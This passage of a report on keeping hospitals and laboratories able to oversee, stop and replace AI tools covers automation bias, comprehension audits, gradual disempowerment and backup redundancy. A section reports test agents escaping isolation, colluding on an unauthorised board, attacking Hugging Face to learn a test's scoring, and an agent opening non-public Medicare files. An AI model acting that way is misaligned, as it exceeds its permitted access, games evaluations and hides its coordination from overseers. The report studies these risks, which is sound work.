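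For science, Mo proposes automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged results, and full review of the most important claims. This would use scarce reviewers more efficiently, but it is only a proposal.

### Time, authority and warnings

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. The commentary proposes a framework for meeting these conditions but does not report a trial of it. A hospital can at least calculate whether it provides enough time. If 300 drafts a day each need three minutes of checking, the hospital needs 15 hours of reviewers' time a day. If it provides only five hours, each draft gets one minute, and the hospital should either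 hire more reviewers or generate fewer drafts.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. But accountability without time or protection could have the opposite effect. The endocrinologist with the thyroid patient is accountable for her decision, and her fear of liability pushes her toward accepting the AI's warning.

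A randomised trial supports warning doctors about uncertain answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of ratings from three companies' models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

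Qazi and colleagues tested these warnings together, so it is unclear which helped. More importantly, other models may not recognise natural errors as easily as planted ones. Different models often choose the same wrong answer, and the traffic light could then turn green and make the doctor more confident in the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues add that researchers still struggle to measure reliably how certain a language model should be.

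The wording of a warning may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified cell samples with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of sample. They misclassified that type 29% of the time when told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% when told it was "80% correct", and 13% when told it was "20% wrong". The two descriptions mean the same thing, so a hospital could change the wording at almost no cost. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable because they sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

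### Audits of comprehension

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed such audits for companies that use AI to develop more AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An independent auditor would choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change in how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. Bodkin and colleagues compare this to defending a thesis.

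The team would need to thoroughly understand the work's design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and have a good grasp of the main findings. No single person would have to know everything, and nobody would have to explain the model's internals beyond what the field understands. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that contribution, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's permission to release its work and withdraw the affected releases.

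A laboratory could use a similar test before submitting a paper that AI agents helped to write. An examiner might ask why the team excluded certain samples or what result would have disproved its hypothesis. If nobody could answer without asking the AI, the laboratory would have a good reason to delay submission.

No trial has shown that these audits reduce errors. Bodkin and colleagues do offer evidence of the problem they want to solve. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. A team can understand its work well and still make mistakes, so a laboratory that passes an audit would still need to check the data and code.

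## Whether people can still stop a system they depend on

Once a reviewer or auditor finds a fault, somebody has to decide whether to stop the system. That decision gets harder as an institution comes to depend on the system, even if the institution keeps the same right to stop it.

### The cost of interruption

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution stops a faulty system only if it expects more harm from continuing than from interrupting the system.
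2. Dependence raises the harm of interruption, because the people and procedures that would take over have decayed or disappeared.
3. Therefore, the more an institution depends on a system, the larger the faults it will tolerate, although its right to stop the system never changed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes close to this argument. It describes an organisation that keeps formal control of a system, through legal authority and physical access, but loses much of its effective control because it has no workable alternative and finds it harder and harder to intervene. The paper bases this on reasoning about how institutions work and does not measure it.

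Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals use the same AI triage tool, and a fault in it harms three patients a week at each. One hospital has practised sorting patients by hand, so stopping the tool would harm only one patient a week, through delays. The other has not kept up this fallback, so stopping the tool would harm five a week.

| | Prepared hospital | Dependent hospital |
|---|---|---|
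| Patients harmed per week if the tool keeps running | 3 | 3 |
| Patients harmed per week if the hospital stops it | 1 | 5 |
| Less harmful choice | Stop | Keep running |

The dependent hospital's managers are right to keep using the tool, given the staff they have. Their mistake was letting the fallback deteriorate earlier, and as a result two more patients are harmed each week than would be with a sound fallback. The prepared hospital will stop the tool for any fault that harms more than one patient a week, while the dependent hospital will keep using it as long as the fault harms fewer than five.

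Comparing one week at a time can also mislead the dependent hospital. Suppose stopping the tool would harm five patients in the first week, then four, three and two as staff got back into practice, and one a week from the fifth week on. Over the first five weeks, stopping would harm 15 patients, as many as continuing would. After that, stopping would spare two patients a week. The hospital should therefore stop the tool if a repair will take longer than five weeks, but managers who look only at next week's harm would keep using it. If the experienced staff have left, practice won't bring the harm down.

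Also, managers can weigh only the harm they know about. If the prepared hospital traces just one in four of its harmed patients to the tool, it will count 0.75 harmed patients a week. That is less than the harm it expects from stopping, so it will leave the tool running even though it has a sound fallback.

The premise about when institutions stop a system is a simplification. Hospitals also care about revenue and liability, and the harm from stopping a system is easier to see than the harm from continuing to use it. A cancelled operation affects a known patient on a known date, whereas a missed diagnosis may not be discovered for years. This probably biases managers toward continuing, although a scandal could push them to stop a tool that still does more good than harm.

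A hospital can sometimes stop using a faulty tool for only some of its patients. If the fault affects only patients with chest pain, nurses can assess those patients by hand and use the tool for everyone else. Even a hospital that depends on the tool may have enough skilled staff for that. But somebody first has to work out which patients the fault affects, and a partial stop won't help if it affects everyone.

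Some evidence supports the argument, but none of it tests the whole argument. When the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in 2020, its staff could still watch for sepsis themselves, so stopping the model caused comparatively little disruption. The Change Healthcare attack, an ordinary IT failure, showed how disruptive a stoppage becomes when no substitute is ready in time. No known study has compared how hospitals with good and bad fallbacks respond to the same AI fault.

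### The same argument for a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could permanently deprive humanity of influence over the economy, culture and governments, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They consider this loss an existential catastrophe because people might eventually be unable to secure even their basic needs.

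Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect all of them for long. If AI did the work and produced most of the tax revenue, the government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

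Competition weakens human oversight of AI. A company that insists on close oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A medical student who expects AI to read scans may choose another specialty. If enough students do the same, there will be too few radiologists ten years later, whether or not the AI turns out to be good enough.

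One institution can correct another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also flow the other way, since companies that grow rich on AI can lobby against regulation. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they have an income but now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

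Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about the economy, culture and the state, but they say similar arguments apply to research. They want researchers to measure how much influence people keep over research, and suggest requiring AI output that people can understand well enough to navigate science on their own. Research also matters to their thesis because a society would rely on scientists and doctors to discover that its institutions were harming people. If these experts could no longer check an AI's analysis, the society might not discover the harm.

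*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want, even while doctors and other people still take part in it.

The evidence gets thinner as the argument moves from individual institutions to the whole of society:

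| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and laboratories rely on AI for part of their work | Observed |
| People lose unaided skill after working with AI | Reported in the Polish colonoscopy study, but not confirmed in Norway |
| Institutions tolerate larger faults as their fallbacks decay | Inferred from the cost of interruption |
| Institutions that need people less also serve them less well | Inferred, partly from oil-rich states |
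| Losses in the economy, culture and government make one another worse | Conjecture for AI, though wealth has often bought political influence |
| The loss becomes permanent | Conjecture |

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is lacking partly because nobody has ever seen a society without the protection that comes from being needed, and this makes the protection hard to recognise. A later version of their work appeared at a machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experimental results. They believe people can still prevent the outcome, but say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

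In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more modest claim about a similar danger. He argues that several harms from AI, including failures that shut down hospitals, could combine into a catastrophe. He compares his work to NASA's planning for failed missions, which looks for failures plausible enough to prepare for without trying to prove that they will happen. Gradual disempowerment should be treated the same way, as a reason to measure whether institutions can still work without AI but not as a basis for estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

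### Replacing the technology

One objection is that institutions have often replaced technologies they relied on, because people notice what is happening to them and react. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, who holds this view, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, protests and political conflict. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects different countries to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide slide less likely.

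People have sometimes replaced large systems they depended on. Railways in the United States once used more than twenty incompatible track widths. In 1886, southern railways moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in two days so that northern trains could run on it. The FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini and the three weeks without Fable 5 suggest that AI models can be replaceable too.

But the southern railways had spent months preparing, and the FDA already had Gemini inside Elsa. These cases show that preparation makes interruption easy, which the argument about the difficulty of interruption also implies. Both also involved swapping one technology for another. A hospital that has to return to human judgment needs people who still have it, and it can't get them in place over a weekend.

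Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail. He describes how sunk costs and settled routines can lock a society into a technology, and he imagines a bloc of workers and companies whose livelihoods depend on AI defending it against its critics. He says his historical comparisons are aids to thinking rather than predictions. They weaken the claim that people would drift into disempowerment without resisting, but they don't show whether resistance would succeed.

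### Relying on competition

Competition may give an institution an alternative before it becomes too dependent on one system to stop using it. Competition regulators reason similarly when they judge a market by whether customers have a choice of supplier. If the dependent hospital could switch to another company's triage tool that harmed only one patient a week, it would have no reason to keep a tool that harmed three.

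This reply succeeds if the hospital has already tested the other tool and the two don't share the fault. They do share it if both run on the same foundation model, or if they run on different models that make the same mistake, as different models often do. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also doubts that the market is broad enough, since a few providers dominate it. It argues that institutions need people who can understand and repair their systems, which buying from a second supplier doesn't provide.

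Competition between hospitals may make them more dependent on AI. Suppose one hospital pays four extra nurses to keep its staff practised in manual triage. In a year when the AI doesn't fail, that hospital looks more expensive than its neighbour. An insurer or health ministry that rewards the cheaper hospital will encourage both to let their manual skills decline, unless it also pays to maintain them.

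### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised the withdrawal of Codex, think AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, and argue that the last is slow where safety is critical. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

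*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends investing heavily in resilience, which spreads defences across society, rather than simply waiting. It prefers this to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, an approach it calls brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

Slow adoption gives hospitals time to build fallbacks, but AI note-taking tools have spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from others, and note-taking may well not count as highly consequential. A hospital can still come to depend on AI for less consequential tasks, for instance if it books so many patients that doctors no longer have time to write their own notes.

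*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, adds that gradual problems are easier to understand once they have begun, and that people could by then use better AI to solve them. It concludes that much of the work on them can wait. But with sudden disasters, waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late.

Waiting makes a tool harder to stop if dependence on it is growing. Suppose stopping a tool would harm one patient a week in its first year of use, two in the second, and so on. A hospital that discovers in the second year that the tool has a fault that harms three patients a week will stop using it. A hospital that discovers the same fault in the fourth year won't, even though it has the same right to stop, because stopping would then harm four. Delay is therefore reasonable for a problem that somebody is measuring, provided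 the fallback stays sound in the meantime.

### Whether humans would really lose power

The same essay argues that gradual disempowerment might not affect everyone. Even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own the companies and the computers, and they could have AI invest for them. A few heads of government and company leaders could ask truthful AI systems for warnings and agree to avoid disaster. According to the essay, the process would therefore probably end in extreme concentration of power among humans, unless the AI is misaligned. Its rough guess is that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power.

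The essay is probably right if "aligned" means that AI serves the true interests of humanity. But an AI can do exactly what its owner wants and still serve everyone else badly. For example, a hospital group could use an obedient scheduling system to favour its most profitable patients. Concentrated power would also be enough to take control away from a hospital or laboratory, because the people in charge of the model would be somewhere else.

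Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital won't protect people's power, because the English landed aristocracy lost out to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Matthew Barnett, a critic of their thesis, points out in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper that most people don't regard the aristocracy's decline as a bad thing. He has argued that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

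Barnett's objection is about whether the loss would matter, so Kulveit and colleagues could still be right about how it would happen. For patients, whether it matters depends less on who holds power than on whether they get good care and can object when they don't. An aristocrat who lost his influence could still call a doctor, but if a hospital can no longer correct its AI, its patients have nobody who can act on their objections.

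### Control that people never had

People also lack full control over infrastructure that contains no AI. A hospital can't decide how the electricity grid runs, and few of its staff could repair a scanner. Chin and colleagues cite a writer who concludes that people can't lose control of AI because they never had it. But Chin and colleagues hold that control comes in levels, so losing it at a lower level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one.

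The electricity grid illustrates those levels. A hospital doesn't control the grid, but it has a generator, so it can usually keep operating through a power cut. A power cut is also obvious, whereas an AI tool can keep producing plausible answers after it has gone wrong, and working with it may weaken the judgment people need to notice. The grid comparison shows that hospitals can live with infrastructure they don't control, provided they have a fallback that works and somebody notices when the infrastructure fails.

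### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In the examples so far, a person has to act on the AI's answer before it has any effect. Autonomous research systems take some of those actions themselves. Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, writes in Newsday that such systems already carry out chemical experiments, analyse data, and generate and test hypotheses. They can change their approach during the work without waiting for a person.

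No general licence for research agents exists, so what they may do without approval depends mostly on the laboratory that sets them up. A laboratory may let an agent read papers, write code and analyse any data it can access. It may also let software choose the next experiment and send it to a robot. Experiments involving patients, animals or dangerous materials still need the same permission as before, even when an AI designs them.

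People can intervene when they set the goal and budget, approve the plan, watch the experiment, interpret the results or decide what to publish. Each step they hand over lengthens the time before anyone has a reason to check the work. In the imagined enzyme laboratory, a robot tests 200 enzymes a night. If a scientist approves each batch, a fault in the selection can spoil 200 tests before she can catch it. If the software runs by itself for a week, the fault can spoil 1,400 tests, and each night's results may make the next night's selection worse.

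Stopping the robot then solves only part of the problem, because the bad results are still in the database and a colleague may have begun planning a drug trial around them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. For the laboratory, stopping the process means tracing every decision based on the bad results.

People may not catch an automated laboratory's mistakes until after its results are published. In 2023, the A-Lab, an early automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days, and its creators reported in *Nature* that it had made about 40 new materials. Outside chemists then examined the published data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new.

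Hosseini thinks science doesn't need autonomous tools at all. He would rather have AI check human work than have humans check AI's work. He accepts that continuous operation can be useful, as in reading genomes, but doubts that autonomy saves money after the costs of oversight and repeating faulty work are included. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for those costs. His approach would keep a person involved in every decision, but would give up the main attraction of an automated laboratory, its ability to run unattended.

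As a compromise, the laboratory could set automatic limits that cap the robot's spending, restrict it to approved chemicals and halt it when a control sample gives an impossible result. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such limits can act before anyone understands what has gone wrong. The limits help against dangers that somebody anticipated, but none of the three would stop the robot from using a harmless but wrongly chosen enzyme.

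### Agents that broke out of their tests

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Computer Weekly, found that autonomous agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure. It also judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI acts beyond human control. The report predates the clearest case so far of agents going outside the limits of a test.

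That case began on 11 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it moved to contain them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR inferred from the agents' behaviour and recorded reasoning that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

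OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop the test at any time, and doing so would have caused little disruption because no patient's care depended on these agents. The delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know it needed to stop the test. A hospital with fewer specialists and less access to a model's records might take even longer to realize it should stop a system. On the other hand, a real attack is harder to spot in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to behave like attackers, than it would be from an agent that normally books appointments.

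In June 2026, an AI agent under test also opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A health agency in this position has no control over the agent, because it didn't choose the agent and can't switch it off. It can't work out which files the agent opened or whom to warn until it notices the intrusion in its own access records or hears about it from the developer.

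Neither incident involved an automated laboratory or a hospital's own AI, so it is conjecture that agents there would behave the same way. The delay is easier to apply elsewhere because it reflects how long people took to notice. If the enzyme laboratory took nine days to discover a fault, its robot would have tested 1,800 badly chosen enzymes by then. A rule that halts the robot after three nights without a scientist's approval would limit the number to 600, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

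## Backup systems and why they can fail together

An institution with a sound fallback can stop using a faulty tool and can get through an outage or the tool's withdrawal. Engineers call a second way of doing the same job redundancy. It helps only if whatever disables the first way doesn't also disable the second.

### Four kinds of backup

The times in this table are rough judgements, since they depend heavily on how much preparation an institution has done.

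| Backup | Protects well against | Takes over within | Main costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier's model | An outage, withdrawal or new terms at the first supplier | Minutes if staff have connected and tested it, otherwise weeks or months | A second contract and a second round of validation | Both models need the same cloud or record system, or make the same mistake |
| An open-weight model on the institution's own computers | Loss of the supplier, the cloud or the internet | Minutes if it is already running, otherwise months | A server, validation and skilled staff | The institution's own power, network or server fails |
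| An older rule-based tool | Faults peculiar to AI models | Minutes | Keeping the rules up to date | It covers only the situations its designers foresaw |
| Trained people with paper procedures | Nearly any computer failure | At once, but at a slower pace | Salaries and practice time | Too few people are on duty, or they are out of practice |

A second supplier can replace the first quickly only if somebody has prepared it, as the FDA had when it moved Elsa to Gemini. Customers who have built everything around one company's cloud find it harder to leave. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo and lists accumulated technical problems, systems that don't work together, and fees for moving data out as obstacles. Boost has an interest in the subject because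 he sells an alternative to the American clouds, but a hospital can check each of these obstacles for itself.

On many wards, nurses already add up points for a patient's pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure, and call a doctor when the total passes a threshold. A simple rule-based score like this could back up an AI tool that predicts which patients will get worse. Nurses can calculate it by hand, and it is unlikely to share a language model's odd mistakes because it wasn't trained on the same text. But it can't be used to interpret scans or referral letters.

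Trained people can handle the widest range of failures, but they may still depend on the computers. If the blank forms and the telephone list are stored only on the network drive, nobody can print them when the network is down.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a tool and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

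Most backups share some causes of failure with the system they replace. Engineers usually allow for this with the beta-factor model, which Rausand describes in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides. The model splits each system's failures into two parts. A share *b* has a common cause and hits both systems at once, and the rest are independent. If each system fails with probability *q*, then the probability that both fail is

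*bq* + [(1 − *b*)*q*]²

With *q* at 1% and *b* at 0.3%, the first term is 0.3% and the second is 0.005%. Both systems are therefore down together about 0.3% of the time, or nearly 27 hours a year, which is thirty times as long as if they failed independently.

A third system with the same weakness would hardly help. Three independent systems would fail together 0.0001% of the time, but with *b* at 0.3 the rate stays at 0.3%, because the common cause disables the third system too. Reducing *b* to 0.05 with only two systems would cut joint failures to about 0.06%. A hospital with two backups on one network would probably gain more by moving one off the network than by buying a third.

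The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, estimates *b* from about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation and different maintenance staff. According to Rausand, the answers give values between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors. These ranges can't be applied to AI models, because companies don't design them to fail differently from one another.

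The model is also crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every system at once, although a real one might disable only two out of three. Rausand adds that the model holds each system's total failure rate constant, so lowering *b* in the model raises the number of independent failures. In practice, removing a common cause should reduce the total number of failures.

Rausand looks for common causes by separating the root cause, which explains why one thing failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. In Singapore's 2026 hospital outage, the root cause was a missed security update and the coupling factor was the DNS service that both data centres used. He lists typical coupling factors, including shared software, staff, procedures and location. A hospital could check each of its backups against this list.

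Backups can also fail in a cascade, when one system's failure overloads the next. If a leading model stopped working, thousands of customers might switch to the same competitor at once and overwhelm it. Reserving capacity in the contract with a backup supplier would reduce this risk.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having several people write the same program separately and then taking a vote among the programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

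Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

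The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university often failed together with programs from the other, so shared teachers could not explain the pattern.

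Some students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them. These students allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the voting method, and some of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programming in the experiment was too casual and the testing too light, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had no data to show this. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that reached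 the same conclusion and included one of the critics as a participant.

Voting still helped. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Knight and Leveson argued that calculations that assumed the programs failed independently could make the method look much safer than it was, but they never claimed it was useless.

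The method was also expensive, because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. AI has made extra versions much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus therefore repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI systems instead of students. They tested 48 programs, written by models from several companies in three programming languages. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

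Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three that decided by vote failed on an average of 131. Voting removed about two thirds of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A hospital that gives two models the same vaguely worded protocol could get the same misreading from both.

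### Why a second model helps more with outages than with errors

Using models from two companies is good protection against outages if the models run on different clouds. The companies have separate servers, staff and updates, so few events will disable both models. When the first model stops responding, ordinary software can send the question to the second within seconds.

Wrong answers are harder to guard against than outages. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so *b* is probably higher for errors. Errors also don't trigger a switch to the backup, because the first model keeps producing plausible answers, and the second stays idle however good it is. To catch errors, the hospital has to run both models on every case and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computing cost.

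When the models disagree, staff know that at least one is wrong, but not which. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that could deal with this safely. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the pilots had procedures for landing without it. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Medicine often has no such safe default, since a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait for two models to agree. Somebody needs the skill to make the decision unaided.

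### Testing a pair of models on local cases

A hospital can't tell from two models' separate accuracy scores how often both will be wrong at once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI-written programs, most of which measures whether they are correct and not whether they fail independently. The hospital has to give both models the same local cases, with known answers, and count the joint errors. Suppose it tries 1,000:

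| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 914 | 36 |
| First model wrong | 26 | 24 |

Of 1,000 cases, the first model gets 50 wrong and the second gets 60 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about three cases (5% × 6% × 1,000). They are both wrong on 24, eight times as many, so the second model also fails on nearly half of the cases the first one gets wrong.

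The hospital also needs to know how often the wrong answers match. Suppose they match in 18 of the 24 cases in which both models are wrong. Comparing the models would flag 68 cases for staff to review: 26 in which only the first model is wrong, 36 in which only the second is wrong, and six in which both are wrong but give different answers. If staff resolved all 68 correctly, they would reduce the first model's errors from 50 to 18. Nobody would have reason to question those 18, because the models would agree. Reading the joint errors may reveal a pattern. If most involve children, for example, a doctor can assess every child without relying on either model.

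This kind of test is much less useful for rare errors. Suppose each model is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.01% of cases. To be 95% confident that the joint error rate is no higher than that, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without one joint error. At twenty minutes per case, checking them would take an expert 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. It is safer for a hospital to assume that its models share some errors.

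### Open-weight models as a fallback

A supplier cannot withdraw a model that a hospital has saved on its own computers, but the local model may be less capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

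The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open-weight models look better than they are. The post also suggests, more speculatively, that the lag is even longer in real work.

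An average over general tests can't show that a model is safe for a particular clinical task. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, Enda, Saito and colleagues installed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, inside the hospital's closed network (*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, but without access to the relevant documents it got only 10.7% right on 180 questions about material such as the hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines. Its score rose to 81.3% when software supplied the top ten search results, and to 97.2% when it could search and read the documents itself.

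The model was the same each time, so the difference came from how it got its information. The team wrote its own questions and graded the answers automatically, so an outside test might give lower scores. Still, the results suggest that a hospital has to validate the whole local system, including its prompts, documents and data connections. The average lag between open-weight and closed models can also overstate the gap a hospital would face. If its usual product runs on a closed model from last year, a recent open-weight model may well be better.

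Hokkaido's model has about a trillion parameters and runs on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. It can serve 16 requests at once and produce about 900 tokens (word fragments) a second in total. If each answer took 3,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, the server could produce at most about 1,100 answers an hour. This is plenty for one department's drafts, but long documents and tasks with many steps would reduce the number considerably. The hospital no longer depends on a company for the service, but everyone loses it if this one server breaks.

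The platform has been running since 14 September 2026. The team has not yet connected it to the health record or evaluated its effect on staff work. The platform therefore shows that a hospital can run a large model itself, but not that the model could take over clinical work in an emergency.

Many hospitals can't afford such a server. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs too much computing power for easy clinical use. Narrow tasks need much less computing power. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model given extra training to extract specific information from radiology reports matched a leading hosted model at that task, and it ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

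A local model changes only when the hospital changes it, so staff don't face unexpected updates. But it lacks information about drugs and guidelines that appeared after its training, unless staff supply the new documents. Someone also has to fix security holes. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes the open-weight service that University Hospital Bonn runs for more than 10,000 employees, and warns that local systems still rely on outside software that could expose patients' data.

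A hospital may not always be allowed to use a model it has saved. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Chandler reported in June 2026 that the US government was considering blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. A ban could stop public hospitals from using a model already on their servers. A local model may also share the closed model's mistakes, particularly if its developer trained it on the closed model's answers, so the hospital should test whether the two make the same errors.

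### A fallback plan

The American Hospital Association advises planning for 30 days or longer without a supplier. It recommends that clinical teams, rather than the IT department, work out how care would continue, including how doctors would diagnose a stroke while the system that stores scans is down.

The imagined radiology department receives 100 scans a day and can report 110 with its drafting tool but only 60 without it. Its plan would start with a list of everything the tool needs, marked to show which of those things each backup also needs.

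The department would then set a minimum service level, such as reporting every suspected stroke within the hour. At 60 scans a day, a 30-day outage would leave a backlog of 1,200 scans, which would take 120 days to clear. The plan therefore has to specify which 40 scans a day the department will postpone, cancel or send elsewhere.

A backup also needs a rule for when to switch to it. In an outage, radiologists could switch to the second model after ten minutes, and dictate urgent reports themselves if that fails too. To detect errors, a radiologist could independently check 200 randomly chosen drafts a week, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. If 1% of drafts normally contain a serious error, she would expect to find about two a week. Stopping the tool whenever she finds seven or more in a week would cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the error rate rose to 5%,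 this rule would detect the increase in the first week nearly nine times out of ten.

When the first model makes errors, staff should run the cases it got wrong through the second model before switching to it. If the second model makes the same mistakes, the radiologists need to take over directly.

A named person on every shift should have the authority to take the tool offline without asking managers or the supplier. ECRI recommends defined roles and a clear route for urgent decisions, and advises hospitals to find out how long each supplier expects recovery to take. The plan should also name who decides when the tool is safe to turn back on.

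### Drills and the cost of idle capacity

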